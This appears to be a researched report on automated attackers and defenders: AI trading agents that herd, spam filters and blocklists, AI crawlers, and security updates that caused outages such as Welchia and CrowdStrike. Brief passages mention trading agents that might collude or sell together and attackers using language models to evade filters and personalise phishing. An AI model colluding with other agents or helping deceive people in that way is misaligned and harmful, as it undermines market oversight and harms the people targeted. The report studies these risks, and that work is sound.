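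A 2026 simulation by Ross and colleagues, cited by Wang and Saxena, also points to this problem. AI traders that read the same misleading commentary mispriced shares together, and more capable models acted more alike. Better models may therefore each make fewer mistakes but make more of them at the same time as other models.

The study did not include human traders, so it doesn't show that human investors would have done better. People and older trading programs fell for the same hoaxes when those hoaxes were new. In *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025), language models paid more attention than people to what an asset was worth, and they did not produce the large bubbles that human traders do. Their strategies also varied less. AI traders could therefore make ordinary markets calmer but be more likely than humans to sell all at once when something misleads them.

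### Warnings in 2026

The Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* had raised this possibility in April 2025, warning that firms using more advanced AI might take similar positions and act alike under stress. After its March 2026 meeting, the Bank's Financial Policy Committee, which watches for threats to the whole financial system, said the risks from AI were likely to increase, "potentially rapidly". It asked for more work on AI agents in payments and markets, according to the Bank of England's *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 27 March 2026* (2026). A parliamentary committee had accused the Bank of waiting to see what happened, but the Bank rejected this in a letter and said it was testing for herding that could amplify a sell-off, according to Reuters' *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system* (2026).

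In June Breeden asked whether markets need guardrails, similar to circuit breakers or kill switches, to limit or stop trading across a whole market if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. Wang and Saxena describe this speech as a warning that agents could trigger a meltdown, which is somewhat stronger than what Breeden said. In November another committee member, Jonathan Hall, added that trading agents might collude or threaten the supply of willing buyers and sellers (Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*). The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published later that month, said recent incidents had shown how hard it is to control both individual agents and groups of them.

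American legislators have concentrated on small investors. Seven Democratic members of the House of Representatives, led by Foster and Sherman (2026), sent the SEC 13 questions on 23 June. They noted that brokers say in their own disclosures that they do not supervise, monitor or audit the agents customers connect. They asked whether the SEC had required limits on positions and order sizes, and whether it had studied herding or the danger of agents acting on manipulated information and social media rumours.

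The British and American documents both describe what could happen, and neither reports a crash caused by AI agents. The Bank of England is now working on a simulation with Germany's central bank and the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which central banks own. The simulation, BIS's *Project Logos*, will compare portfolio managers based on language models with ones that follow simple rules, to identify what makes them act alike. The comparison could help show how much of the danger comes from language models and how much from automated trading in general.

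## Spam filters, blocklists and the people they block by mistake

Automated attackers and defenders have fought over email for more than twenty years without a sudden breakdown like the Flash Crash. Spam software sends tens of billions of messages a day and filters discard nearly all of them within seconds, while the people behind both revise their programs over days or weeks. Bystanders are harmed steadily, as legitimate messages vanish and people can't open a website because a stranger who shares their network address misbehaved.

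### Moves and countermoves

Early spam filters followed rules that people wrote, such as discarding every message that mentioned Viagra. Filters that learn from examples later replaced many of these rules. The usual method, naive Bayes, counts how often each word appears in known spam and in known legitimate mail. The filter then treats each word in a new message as evidence for or against spam, and adds up the evidence as if the words were independent. Nobody has to write the rules, and new examples keep the filter up to date.

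Spammers responded by writing "VIagrA", splitting words with punctuation and padding their messages with harmless text. Some put the whole advertisement in an image, which text-only filters could not check. When filters began to recognise text in images, spammers added specks and wavy lines that interfered with the software but left the text readable to people.

Large email providers also asked users to mark spam, so that a few complaints could stop a campaign before it reached everyone else. Spammers responded by opening accounts and voting "not spam" on their own messages. In four months of Yahoo data from 2009, users who had never marked anything as spam cast 63% of the "not spam" votes, according to Conversable Economist's *The Economics of Spam* (2012), which summarises a paper by the economists Justin Rao and David Reiley.

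Defenders can also ignore the text and look at the sender. A blocklist is a shared list of senders or IP addresses, the numerical addresses of internet connections, whose traffic its users refuse. Spammers therefore needed a constant supply of addresses that weren't yet listed, which they got from botnets, networks of ordinary people's computers infected with malicious software. Rustock, the largest botnet on record in 2012, had infected over a million computers and could send 30 billion messages a day.

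Other spammers opened free accounts at the big providers, whose addresses couldn't be blocked without losing too much legitimate mail. In 2011 Yahoo had 2.5 million sign-ups a day. It closed a quarter of the new accounts immediately and another quarter within a week. Providers made people read distorted letters before opening an account, and made these puzzles harder as software got better at solving them, until many legitimate users struggled too. Spammers hired people to solve them. The advertised price fell from nearly $10 per thousand puzzles in 2007 to $1 in 2009, or a tenth of a cent per puzzle.

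Three authentication standards address forged senders. SPF lets the owner of a domain such as example.com list the servers that may send its mail. DKIM adds a cryptographic signature, and DMARC sets out what the receiving server should do when these checks fail. Since February 2024, Google has required all three from anyone who sends more than 5,000 messages a day to Gmail users.

But a valid signature shows only where a message came from. *VBSpam email security comparative review* (Răileanu and Luca, 2026) describes a phishing message (one that tries to trick people into giving up passwords or money) whose sender posed as the Danish domain registry. The attacker had typed the fake warning into a help-desk ticket in Jira, a widely used business service, so Jira's trusted servers sent and signed it. Another attack came from a Microsoft 365 account that had probably been hijacked, with the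 dangerous link hidden inside an attached document. Blocking Jira or Microsoft would stop such messages, but it would also stop a huge amount of ordinary business mail.

### Adversarial classification

A spammer who knows how a filter works can look for the easiest change that gets a message through. In *Adversarial Classification* (2004), Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues worked out how a filter could anticipate that change.

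Take a simple filter that checks for only two words, "pills" and "agenda". Suppose that 1,000 spam messages and 1,000 legitimate ones include the following:

| Message contains | Spam, originally | Spam, after the spammer adapts | Legitimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| "pills" only | 900 | 0 | 2 |
| "pills" and "agenda" | 1 | 901 | 3 |

The operator considers one lost legitimate message as bad as 100 delivered spam messages, so the filter blocks a group only if spam outnumbers legitimate mail by more than 100 to 1. At first it blocks messages that contain only "pills", where the ratio is 450 to 1, and delivers those that contain both "pills" and "agenda". Adding "agenda" costs the spammer 1 cent and a delivered message is worth 20 cents, so the spammer adds the word to every message, and all 901 messages get through.

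To anticipate this, the filter must work out which original spam messages the spammer would have changed into the one that just arrived. A message with both words could have started as any of the 900 that mentioned only pills. Among messages with both words, spam therefore outnumbers legitimate mail by about 300 to 1, so the filter blocks them. The filter can now deliver messages that mention only pills, because a spammer trying to beat the old filter would never send one.

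The improved filter also blocks different people by mistake. It delivers the two legitimate messages that the old filter blocked, but blocks the three that the old filter delivered, although none of the senders did anything differently.

Dalvi and colleagues tested a filter that anticipates how spammers will change their messages, using 481 spam messages and 2,412 legitimate ones from a linguistics discussion list. An ordinary naive Bayes filter missed 94 spam messages and blocked two legitimate ones. When a simulated spammer could add up to 20 words to each message, the ordinary filter missed all 481, while the anticipating filter missed 93 and blocked nothing legitimate. When the spammer replaced words with synonyms instead, the ordinary filter missed 408 spam messages, while the anticipating filter missed 164 and blocked one legitimate message.

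When the two sides kept taking turns, they never reached an equilibrium. In the small example, once the filter blocks messages with both words, the spammer does best to drop "agenda", and the filter then does best to return to its original rule. Similarly, in the experiment, words that spammers used as padding stopped being signs of legitimate mail, so spammers abandoned them, and the words became signs of legitimate mail again. The filter's performance alternated between two levels. The filter in the example could end the cycle by blocking every message that mentions pills, but it would then block all five legitimate ones too.

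The method works this well only if each side knows a great deal about the other. Lowd and Meek, in *Adversarial Learning*, call it unrealistic to assume that an attacker knows the filter perfectly, and study attackers who have to reverse-engineer it. The accuracy of the filter's predictions about the spammer matters at least as much. If those predictions are wrong, the filter may have become more lenient toward the messages the spammer actually sends, as it would if a careless spammer kept sending plain advertisements for pills.

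### A stalemate that favours large providers

Individual tricks go in and out of use, but filters' catch rates have hardly changed. A typical good filter in Virus Bulletin's *VBSpam comparative review March 2016* (2016) caught 99.95% of spam. In the May 2026 test that Răileanu and Luca describe, eight of the eleven products caught between 99.9% and 99.99%. Google's filters stop 99.9% of spam, according to *An Investigation of Large Language Models and Their Vulnerabilities in Spam Detection* (2025). Yet spam has not gone away. It made up 72.1% of all email in 2012, the lowest share in five years, according to Fortune's *why email spam is on the decline* (2013).

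The overall level of effort on both sides resembles an equilibrium, even though the tactics keep changing. A provider that relaxed its filter would let spam flood its users' inboxes. Because an extra message costs almost nothing to send, a spammer who sent less would usually earn less.

Filtering also works better on a large scale. A provider with hundreds of millions of users sees a new spam campaign early and can spread the cost of its engineers across all of them. Reiley and Rao (2012), in a working version of *The Economics of Spam*, say that this advantage has helped concentrate email in a few providers.

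In the May 2026 test, the free version of Rspamd, an open-source filter, caught only 68% of the spam and blocked 39 of 1,177 legitimate messages. A paid version caught 93% of the spam and blocked two legitimate messages. A skilled administrator could probably get better results from the free version by training it on the organisation's own mail, but a small office may not have one, and moving to Google or Microsoft is easier.

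Email has a kind of pause called greylisting, in which a server temporarily refuses a message from an unfamiliar sender and accepts it if the sender tries again some minutes later. Ordinary mail servers retry automatically, while much spam software used to move on to the next address. Greylisting helped because it made spam take more effort to send, and it helps less against spammers who are willing to retry. It also delays legitimate messages, which is a nuisance when one contains a login code that expires in ten minutes.

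Shutting down a botnet has a larger effect on spam. In March 2011 Microsoft and several partners traced the servers that controlled the Rustock botnet and seized them under US and Dutch court orders. Worldwide spam fell by a third at about the same time, and total email traffic by a quarter. The seizure stopped one attacker, but other spammers carried on, and most email was still spam the following year.

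### What spam cost in 2012

*The Economics of Spam* (Rao and Reiley, 2012) estimated that spam cost American firms and consumers almost $20 billion a year, while spammers and the merchants they advertised took in about $200 million worldwide. The figures are too old to describe email today, but the paper remains the best-known comparison of what spammers gain with what everyone else loses.

The cost has two parts. About $6.5 billion was for filtering software, extra servers and the staff to run them, a figure based on earlier work by a research firm. The rest was the time people spent deleting spam that got past the filters. Stop Junk Mail (2012), a campaign site critical of the estimate, reconstructed the calculation. Of 90 billion spam messages a day, 1.2% reached an inbox, each took five seconds to delete, and an hour of someone's time was worth $25:

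90 billion × 0.012 × 365 × 5/3,600 × $25 ≈ $13.7 billion

If this reconstruction is right, the estimate treats all the world's spam as if Americans had received it. The site also doubts that anyone would have used a few spare seconds a day productively. The economist Joshua Gans, in Digitopoly's *Is SPAM a public policy problem?*, thinks one second per message is more realistic, which cuts this part of the estimate to $2.8 billion and the total to about $9.3 billion.

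So the $20 billion could easily be double the true figure. The main conclusion is better supported, because spending on technology alone was more than 30 times what spammers and their merchants took in.

The revenue estimate drew on work by computer scientists who had infiltrated botnets. In one study they altered 345 million advertisements for medicines to count the responses. Blocklists stopped about three-quarters of the messages, and the remaining 82 million led to 28 attempted purchases.

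A rough check suggests that $200 million is plausible. At that rate, 90 billion messages a day would produce about 2.7 million sales a year, and each would have to bring in about $75, a believable price for an order of pills. A million spam messages would then earn about $6. Spam can be profitable at that level only if sending it is nearly free, which explains why spammers use other people's computers. The low return also explains why some advertisers abandoned spam. According to Fortune, the security company Kaspersky estimated that getting one person to click on a link cost about $4.45 through spam and 10 cents through a Facebook advertisement.

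Reiley and Rao's working version put the loss to society at $100 for every $1 of spammers' profit, about three times the ratio for car theft. They also estimated that the loss would exceed $1 trillion without filters, but acknowledged that people would stop using email long before it got that high. Gans replies that the cost of fighting spam is therefore the price of a system in which strangers can write to each other. He adds that spam also benefits some of the defenders, because security firms sell protection against it and large providers attract customers with good filters.

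### Spam written by language models

Language models have made it easy to write a thousand versions of the same advertisement. Researchers at Columbia University and the University of Chicago worked with Barracuda, an email security company, to find out how many spammers were doing this. They analysed unwanted and malicious messages from February 2022 to April 2025 (Barracuda, *Half the spam in your inbox is generated by AI*, 2025).

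Proving that a language model wrote a particular message is hard, so the researchers assumed that people wrote practically all spam before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. They counted any earlier message that a detector attributed to AI as a mistake, and used those mistakes to judge how far to trust the detector on later mail. By April 2025, they attributed at least 51% of the spam in their sample to language models. The figure was 14% for business email compromise, in which a fraudster typically asks a company's finance staff to send money.

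The headline of Wang (2025), *AI Now Powers Over Half of Spam Emails, Columbia Engineering Research Finds*, applies this finding to spam in general, but the sample came from one company's customers, most of them in countries where English is widely spoken.

The spammers mostly used AI to correct their English and to reword messages, apparently to test which versions got past filters and attracted clicks. Such testing takes little effort and does the reverse engineering that Lowd and Meek studied. The lead researcher, Wei Hao, said better writing makes spam harder to detect, and Barracuda says it probably helps messages get past filters. Both claims are plausible, but the study measured neither effect. Its sample contained only messages that Barracuda had detected, so it could not show how many others got through.

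Tests show no obvious decline among the best filters. Bitdefender's product caught 99.992% of spam in Virus Bulletin's December 2025 *VBSpam email security comparative review* and 99.982% in May 2026, with no false positives either time. Weaker products are less steady. Coro's caught 99.758% in December, 92.759% in the March 2026 edition of the review, and 99.925% in May.

These tests rely heavily on spam sent to trap addresses, which are set up only to collect it. They measure bulk spam well but include few messages written for a particular person, which is where language models may help attackers most. *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* describes an experiment with 7,700 people in which a program searched the web for each person's details and used them to write a phishing message. Almost three times as many people clicked as with generic phishing.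 It made no difference whether a person or a model had written the generic version, so the danger seems to come more from automated research on each person than from polished prose.

Help Net Security's *AI is driving a new kind of phishing at scale* reports that malicious files that do the same thing now often have different digital fingerprints, so shared lists of known bad files catch fewer new ones. Defenders may respond by relying more on the sender's reputation, which most hurts senders who haven't established one.

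### Legitimate mail that never arrives

Nine of the eleven products in the May 2026 test blocked none of the 1,177 legitimate messages, but a filter that wrongly blocks one legitimate message in 400 would still have about a 5% chance of achieving the same result.

People differ on how much worse it is to lose legitimate mail than to let spam through. Virus Bulletin's scoring penalises each percentage point of lost legitimate mail five times as heavily as each percentage point of missed spam. Dalvi and colleagues tried penalties of 10, 100 and 1,000 for each legitimate message lost, against 1 for each spam message delivered. The filter's operator chooses this trade-off, but a job applicant whose message is mistaken for spam has no say in it. If the server rejects the message outright, the applicant usually gets an error notice, but if the message goes into a junk folder, the applicant may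 assume that the employer has read it.

People who run their own mail servers have a harder time getting their mail delivered. A new server has no record of sending legitimate mail, and it often rents its address from a hosting company whose other customers include spammers. Large providers sometimes distrust a whole range of these addresses. Carlos Fenollosa gave up running his personal mail server in 2022, after 23 years, and wrote that the big providers were refusing or hiding its mail however carefully he followed the rules.

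One such account cannot show how common the problem is, but the incentives are clear. If Gmail rejects mail from a server with ten users, Google loses almost nothing, while the ten users lose email contact with a large share of the people they know. Each user who moves to Gmail leaves small servers with even less influence. The contest between spammers and filters has helped to concentrate email among large providers, because they filter better and because other large providers are more likely to accept their mail.

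### Blocked because of a shared address

Blocklists work on the assumption that an address identifies one person or organisation, but often it doesn't. IPv4, the original system of IP addresses, has room for only 4.3 billion addresses, and the central reserves ran out in the early 2010s. Households share an address among their devices, and many internet companies now put hundreds or thousands of customers behind one. Other companies give each customer a new address every day or so, so a blocked address may soon belong to somebody else.

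In *Quantifying the Impact of Blocklisting in the Age of Address Reuse* (2020), Ramanathan, Hossain and colleagues searched 151 public blocklists over 83 days in 2019 and 2020 for addresses that were shared by several users or reassigned from one user to another. To find shared addresses, they contacted users of BitTorrent, a file-sharing network, and recorded when several answered from the same address at once. To find reassigned addresses, they used records from measurement devices that volunteers had connected to their home networks.

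About 60% of the lists contained at least one shared address, and 53% contained at least one that was regularly reassigned to a different user. Among the 2.2 million addresses on the lists, the researchers found 29,700 shared ones (1.4%) and 22,700 reassigned ones (1%), but their methods missed most of the internet. An address shared by 500 people would count as shared only if at least two of them were using BitTorrent at the same moment.

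Most of the shared addresses had only two detectable users, possibly from the same household, and the most on any one address was 78. Blocklists removed shared addresses after ten days on average and dynamic ones after three, but a few stayed listed for all 44 days of the longer observation period. Even a three-day listing can block the wrong person if the address is reassigned by the second day.

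Of 65 network operators who answered the researchers' survey, 85% used blocklists and 59% used them to block traffic directly. Among the 34 who answered questions about accuracy, 76% said the lists were less accurate because users' addresses change, and 56% said the same of large-scale address sharing. The researchers suggest greylisting shared addresses when the threat is spam. During an attack that floods a network with traffic, they accept that operators should block every address on the list, even though this also blocks innocent users.

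Cloudflare, a company that delivers and protects traffic for a large share of the world's websites, has measured the effect from the other side. Giotsas and Fayed, in *One IP address, many users*, trained a program to recognise addresses that internet companies share among their customers, which it did with 98% accuracy. Then they compared these with ordinary addresses:

| | Shared by many customers | Ordinary |
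|---|---|---|
| Typical (median) share of requests from bots | 4.8% | 4.7% |
| Average share of requests from bots | 7% | 13.1% |
| How often websites limit the address's requests | Three times as often | Baseline |

A rate limit caps how many requests an address can make in a given time. A thousand people sharing one address will make more requests than one household, so they reach the cap even if each of them behaves normally. The threefold difference understates the effect on people because it counts addresses, and limiting one shared address can slow down or shut out hundreds of users at once.

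Mistaken blocking affects people in poorer countries most. North American and European organisations received the largest allocations of IP addresses decades ago, before most people in Africa and South Asia were online. Africa and South Asia now have the most users per address and depend heavily on mobile networks, where users commonly share addresses. Someone in Lagos is therefore more likely than someone in Toronto to be locked out for what a stranger did. Cloudflare says its own bot detection does not have this bias and that the limits come from rules its customers set. It also supplies the tools for setting those rules, and says it is working with customers to improve them.

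Moving to IPv6, a newer system with far more addresses, would remove the main reason for sharing addresses. Until then, a website can count requests per login or per browser session instead of per address. But this requires tracking visitors more closely and doesn't help sites that people read without logging in.

### AI crawlers and blocked readers

Website owners are in a similar contest with crawlers, programs that download web pages automatically. Search engines have used crawlers since the 1990s, and AI companies now use them to collect training text and to look up answers for users. Site owners can list the pages they don't want crawlers to visit in a file called robots.txt, but compliance is voluntary. In 2025 many site owners complained that AI crawlers were ignoring the file or using false names. Some crawlers also spread their requests across thousands of home internet connections,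 so blocking them by address risked blocking the households as well.

Crawler traffic is expensive even for a large site. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, reported in April 2025 that the bandwidth used to download its images and videos had grown by 50% since January 2024. Bots accounted for about 35% of page views but 65% of its most expensive traffic. People tend to read the same popular pages, which nearby servers store, while crawlers also request obscure pages that have to come from the main data centres.

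Small sites have fewer ways to cope with crawlers. In January 2025 the programmer Xe Iaso released Anubis, a tool that makes each visitor's browser solve a mathematical puzzle before it can open a page. Solving one puzzle takes little computing time, but a crawler that has to solve millions needs a lot. GNOME, a free software project, was among the first to adopt it. Readers with slow phones sometimes had to wait a minute or more, and those who had turned off JavaScript for security could not get in. An administrator at Fedora, another free software project, went further and temporarily blocked all traffic from Brazil.

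In July 2025 Cloudflare began blocking AI crawlers by default on new customers' sites. This gave small sites a defence they could not have built themselves. But a researcher or a new search engine may now need Cloudflare's approval to read much of the web, just as a small mail server needs Google's and Microsoft's approval to deliver its mail to their users.

Websites trying to keep out AI companies have also restricted archives. The Internet Archive's Wayback Machine keeps copies of web pages that later change or disappear. In August 2025 the discussion site Reddit said it would stop the Archive from copying most of its pages, because AI companies had been taking Reddit's content from the archived copies. By early 2026 the *New York Times* was blocking the Archive's crawlers and the *Guardian* had limited its access, also out of concern about AI companies. AI companies can still pay these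 publishers for a licence or look for another way in, but future historians won't be able to read a deleted page if nobody saved a copy.

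## Cyber defences that took systems down

Software that defends computers and networks can do more harm by mistake than a spam filter that loses a message, because it can delete files, restart machines and cut connections. In August 2003, a program that spread by itself to repair Windows computers forced Air Canada to check in passengers by hand. In July 2024, a faulty update to a security product crashed about 8.5 million computers. In November 2026, while organisations were hurrying to fix flaws that AI had found, the US director of national intelligence blamed such fixes for an outage at the National Security Agency (NSA).

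### Welchia, the worm that installed a patch

A worm is a program that copies itself from one computer to another over a network. The Blaster worm began spreading in August 2003 through a flaw in Windows. Microsoft had released a patch to fix the flaw about a month earlier, but many organisations had not installed it.

A second worm, Welchia (also called Nachi), appeared on 18 August. It entered through the same flaw, shut down Blaster, deleted Blaster's file, downloaded Microsoft's patch and restarted the computer. According to the security company F-Secure, the author programmed Welchia to stop working in 2004 and hid a message in the code that began "I love my wife & baby". Whatever the author intended, Welchia defended computers only against Blaster and entered them without their owners' permission, so to the owners it was another attacker.

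Most of the damage came from how Welchia looked for new computers. It first sent each address a ping, a short message that checks for a machine there. Cisco's *Nachi Worm Mitigation Recommendations* (2003) explains why this overloaded routers, the devices that pass messages between networks. The worm picked addresses at random, and many routers had to do extra work for the first message to each new address. If no machine existed there, the router also had to send back an error message. If 5,000 infected computers each sent 200 pings a second, the routers would receive a million messages a second, nearly all for addresses they had not handled recently.

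Downloading the patch added to the load, and when many computers on one company's network did so at once, that traffic alone could bring the network down, according to Time's *Attack Of The World Wide Worms*. Installing the patch in advance did not fully protect a company, because the Welchia worm could also enter through a second flaw, in Microsoft's web server software. *'Friendly' Welchia Worm Wreaking Havoc* (Naraine, 2003) reports Vincent Weafer of the security company Symantec as saying that the congestion was preventing administrators from cleaning up Blaster.

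The US Navy was among the worst affected. Web services on 50,000 of its computers slowed almost to a standstill, according to Route Fifty's *Welchia worm slows Navy's net to a crawl* (2003). Air Canada had to check in passengers manually at airports across Canada, and its Toronto call centre had trouble, the Associated Press (2003) reported. The worm did not reach the airline's flight operations. In Kentucky, it disrupted the state computers that handled vehicle registration, child support, food stamps and Medicaid, the health programme for people on low incomes, according to CBS News' *New Worms On Cyber-Prowl*. Several universities reported serious slowdowns. Rowe (2003), who ran technology services at Oakland University in Michigan, wrote that a storm of pings had effectively stopped all traffic there, though the university was also dealing with the effects of that month's huge power cut.

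Some of the harm came from efforts to stop Welchia. In September the US State Department could not check visa applicants against its records of criminals and suspected terrorists for nine hours, and it issued no visas without those checks. Officials had quarantined the network that the visa system depended on, according to IT World Canada's *State Department visa system disrupted by virus*, although Welchia had not infected the visa system itself. Cisco warned that filters blocking the file transfers Welchia used could also stop some internet phones from starting, because those phones load their software in the same way.

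The Navy had the patch before Welchia arrived but was still testing it, because earlier patches had caused problems. Its antivirus software could recognise Blaster but not yet Welchia. Captain Chris Christopher, a deputy director of the network, said the Navy had been "erring on the side of caution" and wished it had released the patch two days earlier.

Weaver (2003), a computer scientist at Berkeley, called the Navy's experience the "final nail in the coffin" for defensive worms, but the idea kept returning. In his 2008 essay *Benevolent Worms*, Schneier quotes simulations of a network in which decoy computers detect an outbreak and then spread a fix. Before the fix stopped it, the outbreak infected 5% of a network of 50,000 machines (2,500 machines) and 0.001% of a network of 200 million (2,000 machines), so the simulated outbreak stopped at about the same size in both.

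The result assumes that the fix works, but F-Secure found that Welchia did not always install the patch successfully. Schneier's more basic objection is that good ways of distributing software let people choose whether to install it and let them remove it later, and each of these choices makes a worm spread less well. A worm that sent fewer pings would have done less damage than Welchia, but it would also have reached fewer computers before Blaster did.

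David Perry of the security company Trend Micro told Time, "Virus writers don't do quality assurance." Security companies do, but they can still send out a harmful update faster than anyone can stop it.

### CrowdStrike's 78 minutes

CrowdStrike sells a security product called Falcon to large organisations. Falcon's sensor, the part that runs on customers' computers, works partly inside the kernel, the core of the operating system. This lets it observe every program and stop a malicious one early. But an error in the kernel can crash the whole computer, while an error in an ordinary program usually stops only that program.

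CrowdStrike updated Falcon in two ways. It tested new sensor code extensively, then released it to its own staff, then to customers who had volunteered to go first, and finally to everyone else. Customers could also stay one or two versions behind. The other kind of update, Rapid Response Content, was a data file describing suspicious behaviour for the sensor to look for. An automatic validator checked these files, but CrowdStrike did not release them in stages, and customers could not delay them.

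CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains how one of these files caused the crash. In February 2024 the company added a feature to detect attacks that abuse the channels Windows programs use to communicate. The feature's definition listed 21 pieces of information for the sensor to compare, but the sensor's code supplied only 20.

At first the mismatch did no harm. The tests and the first four updates used a wildcard in the 21st position, so any value would match and the sensor did not need to read one. On 19 July CrowdStrike released an update that required a specific value there. The validator approved the file because it was also written to expect 21 values from the sensor. When the sensor tried to read the missing value, it read past the end of its list into memory it should not have used, and Windows crashed.

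CrowdStrike's update was live for 78 minutes, from 04:09 to 05:27 UTC. Microsoft estimated that it affected 8.5 million Windows machines, an average of nearly 110,000 a minute. Each machine crashed because it had received the same faulty file, so this was not a cascade in which one computer's crash caused the next. The harm spread well beyond CrowdStrike's customers, as airlines cancelled thousands of flights and hospitals postponed operations.

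Withdrawing the file protected computers that had been switched off or offline, but it could not repair the ones that had already crashed. Many crashed again each time they started, before they could download the corrected file, so staff had to delete the bad one by hand. Computers with encrypted disks sometimes needed a recovery key as well. The number of sensors online was above 97% of its earlier level by 24 July and about 99% by 29 July, according to CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024). These percentages include computers that never crashed, so they overstate how quickly the others recovered. Criminals also sent out fake recovery manuals and repair tools that contained malicious software.

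CrowdStrike argues that updates must be fast because attackers have become much faster and defenders need to respond at a similar speed. It also trusted its validator, and earlier updates of this type had worked. These reasons explain why it skipped staged release, but they are a weak defence of that decision for this file. By the company's own account, the update was part of regular operations and was meant to gather information on possible new attack techniques, so a short delay would probably have done customers very little harm.

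Suppose CrowdStrike had sent the faulty file to 1% of the 8.5 million machines that crashed, then waited two hours before sending it to the rest. About 85,000 machines would have crashed, and 8.4 million would have escaped. If one update in 10,000 has such a fault (an invented rate), the wait prevents an average of about 840 crashes per update. It is therefore worthwhile unless it lets attackers break into more than 840 additional machines per update, or more than 84 if a break-in is ten times as bad as a crash. This comparison suggests waiting by default and skipping the wait only for an attack that is already spreading.

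CrowdStrike now releases these files in stages, first to a small group and then to larger groups, and withdraws a file if problems appear. This limits the damage from unforeseen faults. Customers can also choose when and where to accept the files. To fix this particular fault, the company added a check that stops the sensor from reading past the end of its list. It also corrected the number of values and began testing every new file as it had previously tested only the first of each type.

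### The patch rush of November 2026

By late 2026 many organisations had a stronger reason to hurry than CrowdStrike did in July 2024. AI had helped find serious flaws in PHP, a programming language used by websites around the world, and an alert in October urged organisations to install patches. In November the start-up Calif used AI to find a flaw in Java, another widely used language, and US authorities told organisations to patch that too.

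Leaving a system unpatched becomes more dangerous once the patch is released, because attackers can compare the old program with the new one to find the flaw. In November Google reported that hackers were using language models to do this. An organisation that spends a week testing a patch before installing it is exposed during that week to anyone who has found the flaw.

Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*, an Associated Press account, describe a series of failures that followed the PHP alert:

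| Date | Organisation | What went wrong | Explanation given |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 November | Microsoft | Email and workplace tools failed worldwide | Partly a hidden defect in a network fix that Microsoft began installing in the summer |
| 13 November | Federal Aviation Administration | Flights stopped nationwide for more than four hours | A fault in its network |
| 16 November | United Airlines | Departing flights were delayed | A system outage |
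| 16 November | JPMorgan Chase | Payments were delayed | A software bug that affected its hardware |
| 17 November | Apple | App Store and music service were disrupted | An internal update |
| 17 November | Marriott | Customers had trouble signing in | A technical issue |
| 17 November | NSA | An internal network for classified information went offline | Maintenance, according to the NSA; patching after the PHP alert, according to the intelligence director |

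The NSA outage is the only one that an official has linked to the patch rush. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, told Fox News that patching after the PHP alert had caused some systems, including some at the NSA, to "not come back up" as expected. The NSA said its network went down during "scheduled routine maintenance". The two statements may describe the same work, since maintenance often includes patching, but the NSA did not mention PHP in its explanation.

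The other failures are much weaker evidence. Microsoft has not explained what its network fix was for, so the fix may have had nothing to do with security. The company also said that AI had not caused the outage. Government officials and the companies said they had no evidence that the outages were linked or that an attack had caused them. An anonymous source said an attacker had broken into an unclassified CIA system, but the Associated Press reported this as a separate incident.

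Organisations still had reason to fix the flaws. The security work on PHP caused some limited outages and delays, but nobody has published a count of the attacks it prevented. Patches can slow or break the programs they protect, and these effects have been measured in hacking contests between machines. But in 2003, the Navy lost much of its network because it delayed patching to check for such problems.

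### Striking back at the wrong computer

Some defences block an attack and also strike back at the computer it seems to come from. In August 2014 Edward Snowden, the former NSA contractor who had leaked many of the agency's secrets, told *Wired* magazine that an NSA programme called MonsterMind would search internet traffic for signs of a foreign attack, block the attack and strike back with no person involved. Snowden objected that an attacker in China could make an attack appear to come from Russia, and the United States might then strike a Russian hospital. The public account rests on Snowden's description, which does not show that the NSA ever used such a system to strike back.

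During the worm outbreaks of 2003, retaliation could easily have hit the wrong target. Some of the pings recorded in SANS Internet Storm Center's *Increase in ICMP scans* carried false return addresses, so a program that struck back at those addresses would have hit machines that had not sent the pings. Sobig.F, an email worm that spread in the same week as Welchia, used names from each victim's address book as the sender, so people whose computers were clean got the blame.

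Retaliating against the correct address can still harm the wrong people, because attackers usually work through other people's computers. Sobig.F was due to direct infected machines to 20 servers for further instructions, and Time reported that these servers were probably infected themselves. A hospital with Welchia on its computers could have sent thousands of pings to the Navy without anyone at the hospital knowing. If the Navy had retaliated automatically against the computers sending the pings, it would have harmed the hospital.

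Automated retaliation could also start a fight between two defenders. Suppose two countries have systems that strike back when attacked. Someone in a third country sends the first system an attack that appears to come from the second. The first system strikes the second, which strikes back because it is under a real attack. Each strike gives the other side more evidence of an attack, so the exchange continues without further action by the person who started it.

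A defender who blocks the wrong address can unblock it later, but one who damages the wrong computer may be unable to repair it. Retaliation therefore needs stronger evidence than blocking, and collecting that evidence takes time. Investigators happened to have some time with the Sobig.F worm, because a built-in timer determined when infected machines would contact 20 servers for instructions. They took 19 of the servers offline before then, and the last one only sent the machines to a pornographic website.

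### Does defence have to be as fast as attack?

Automatic defence is easiest to justify against worms. SQL Slammer, which spread in 2003, doubled the number of infected machines every 8.5 seconds. At that rate, one infected machine becomes more than 100,000 in less than two and a half minutes. No team of people could agree on a response and carry it out in that time.

Most attacks on particular companies are slower, but they too are speeding up. CrowdStrike measures breakout time, the time attackers take to get from the first computer they enter to a second one or to a more powerful account. The average was 29 minutes in 2025, and the fastest was 27 seconds. The security expert Yagub Rahimov warns that people may struggle to keep up with coordinated groups of AI attackers (Sinkewicz, 2026, *AI expert warns ‘machine-speed’ cyberthreats may require faster defenses than human-led responses*).

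Marcus Hutchins, the researcher who stopped the WannaCry ransomware worm in 2017, accepts the breakout times but rejects the conclusion that companies need AI to defend themselves. He argues in the September 2026 MalwareTech article *Machine Speed is a lie* that companies should remove the opportunities that make speed useful.

The main example is stolen passwords. When a technician logs in to an employee's computer remotely, Windows may keep a scrambled version of the technician's password in memory. An attacker who controls the computer can copy it and use it to log in elsewhere, often without unscrambling it. If the technician's account has access to the whole network, the attacker soon does too. A Windows feature called Credential Guard keeps such secrets where the attacker can't reach them. Companies can also give each computer a different administrator password and block connections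 between computers that don't need to communicate. These measures limit what an attacker can gain by moving fast, because they leave less to steal and fewer computers to reach.

Hutchins also doubts that an AI model would save enough time. If a company needs 30 minutes to contain an attack after detecting it, the average attacker escapes even if detection takes a millisecond. Hutchins estimates that leading models would need between 20 seconds and four and a half minutes to assess attack data the length of the article. An attacker who takes 27 seconds would beat the slower models before they could respond.

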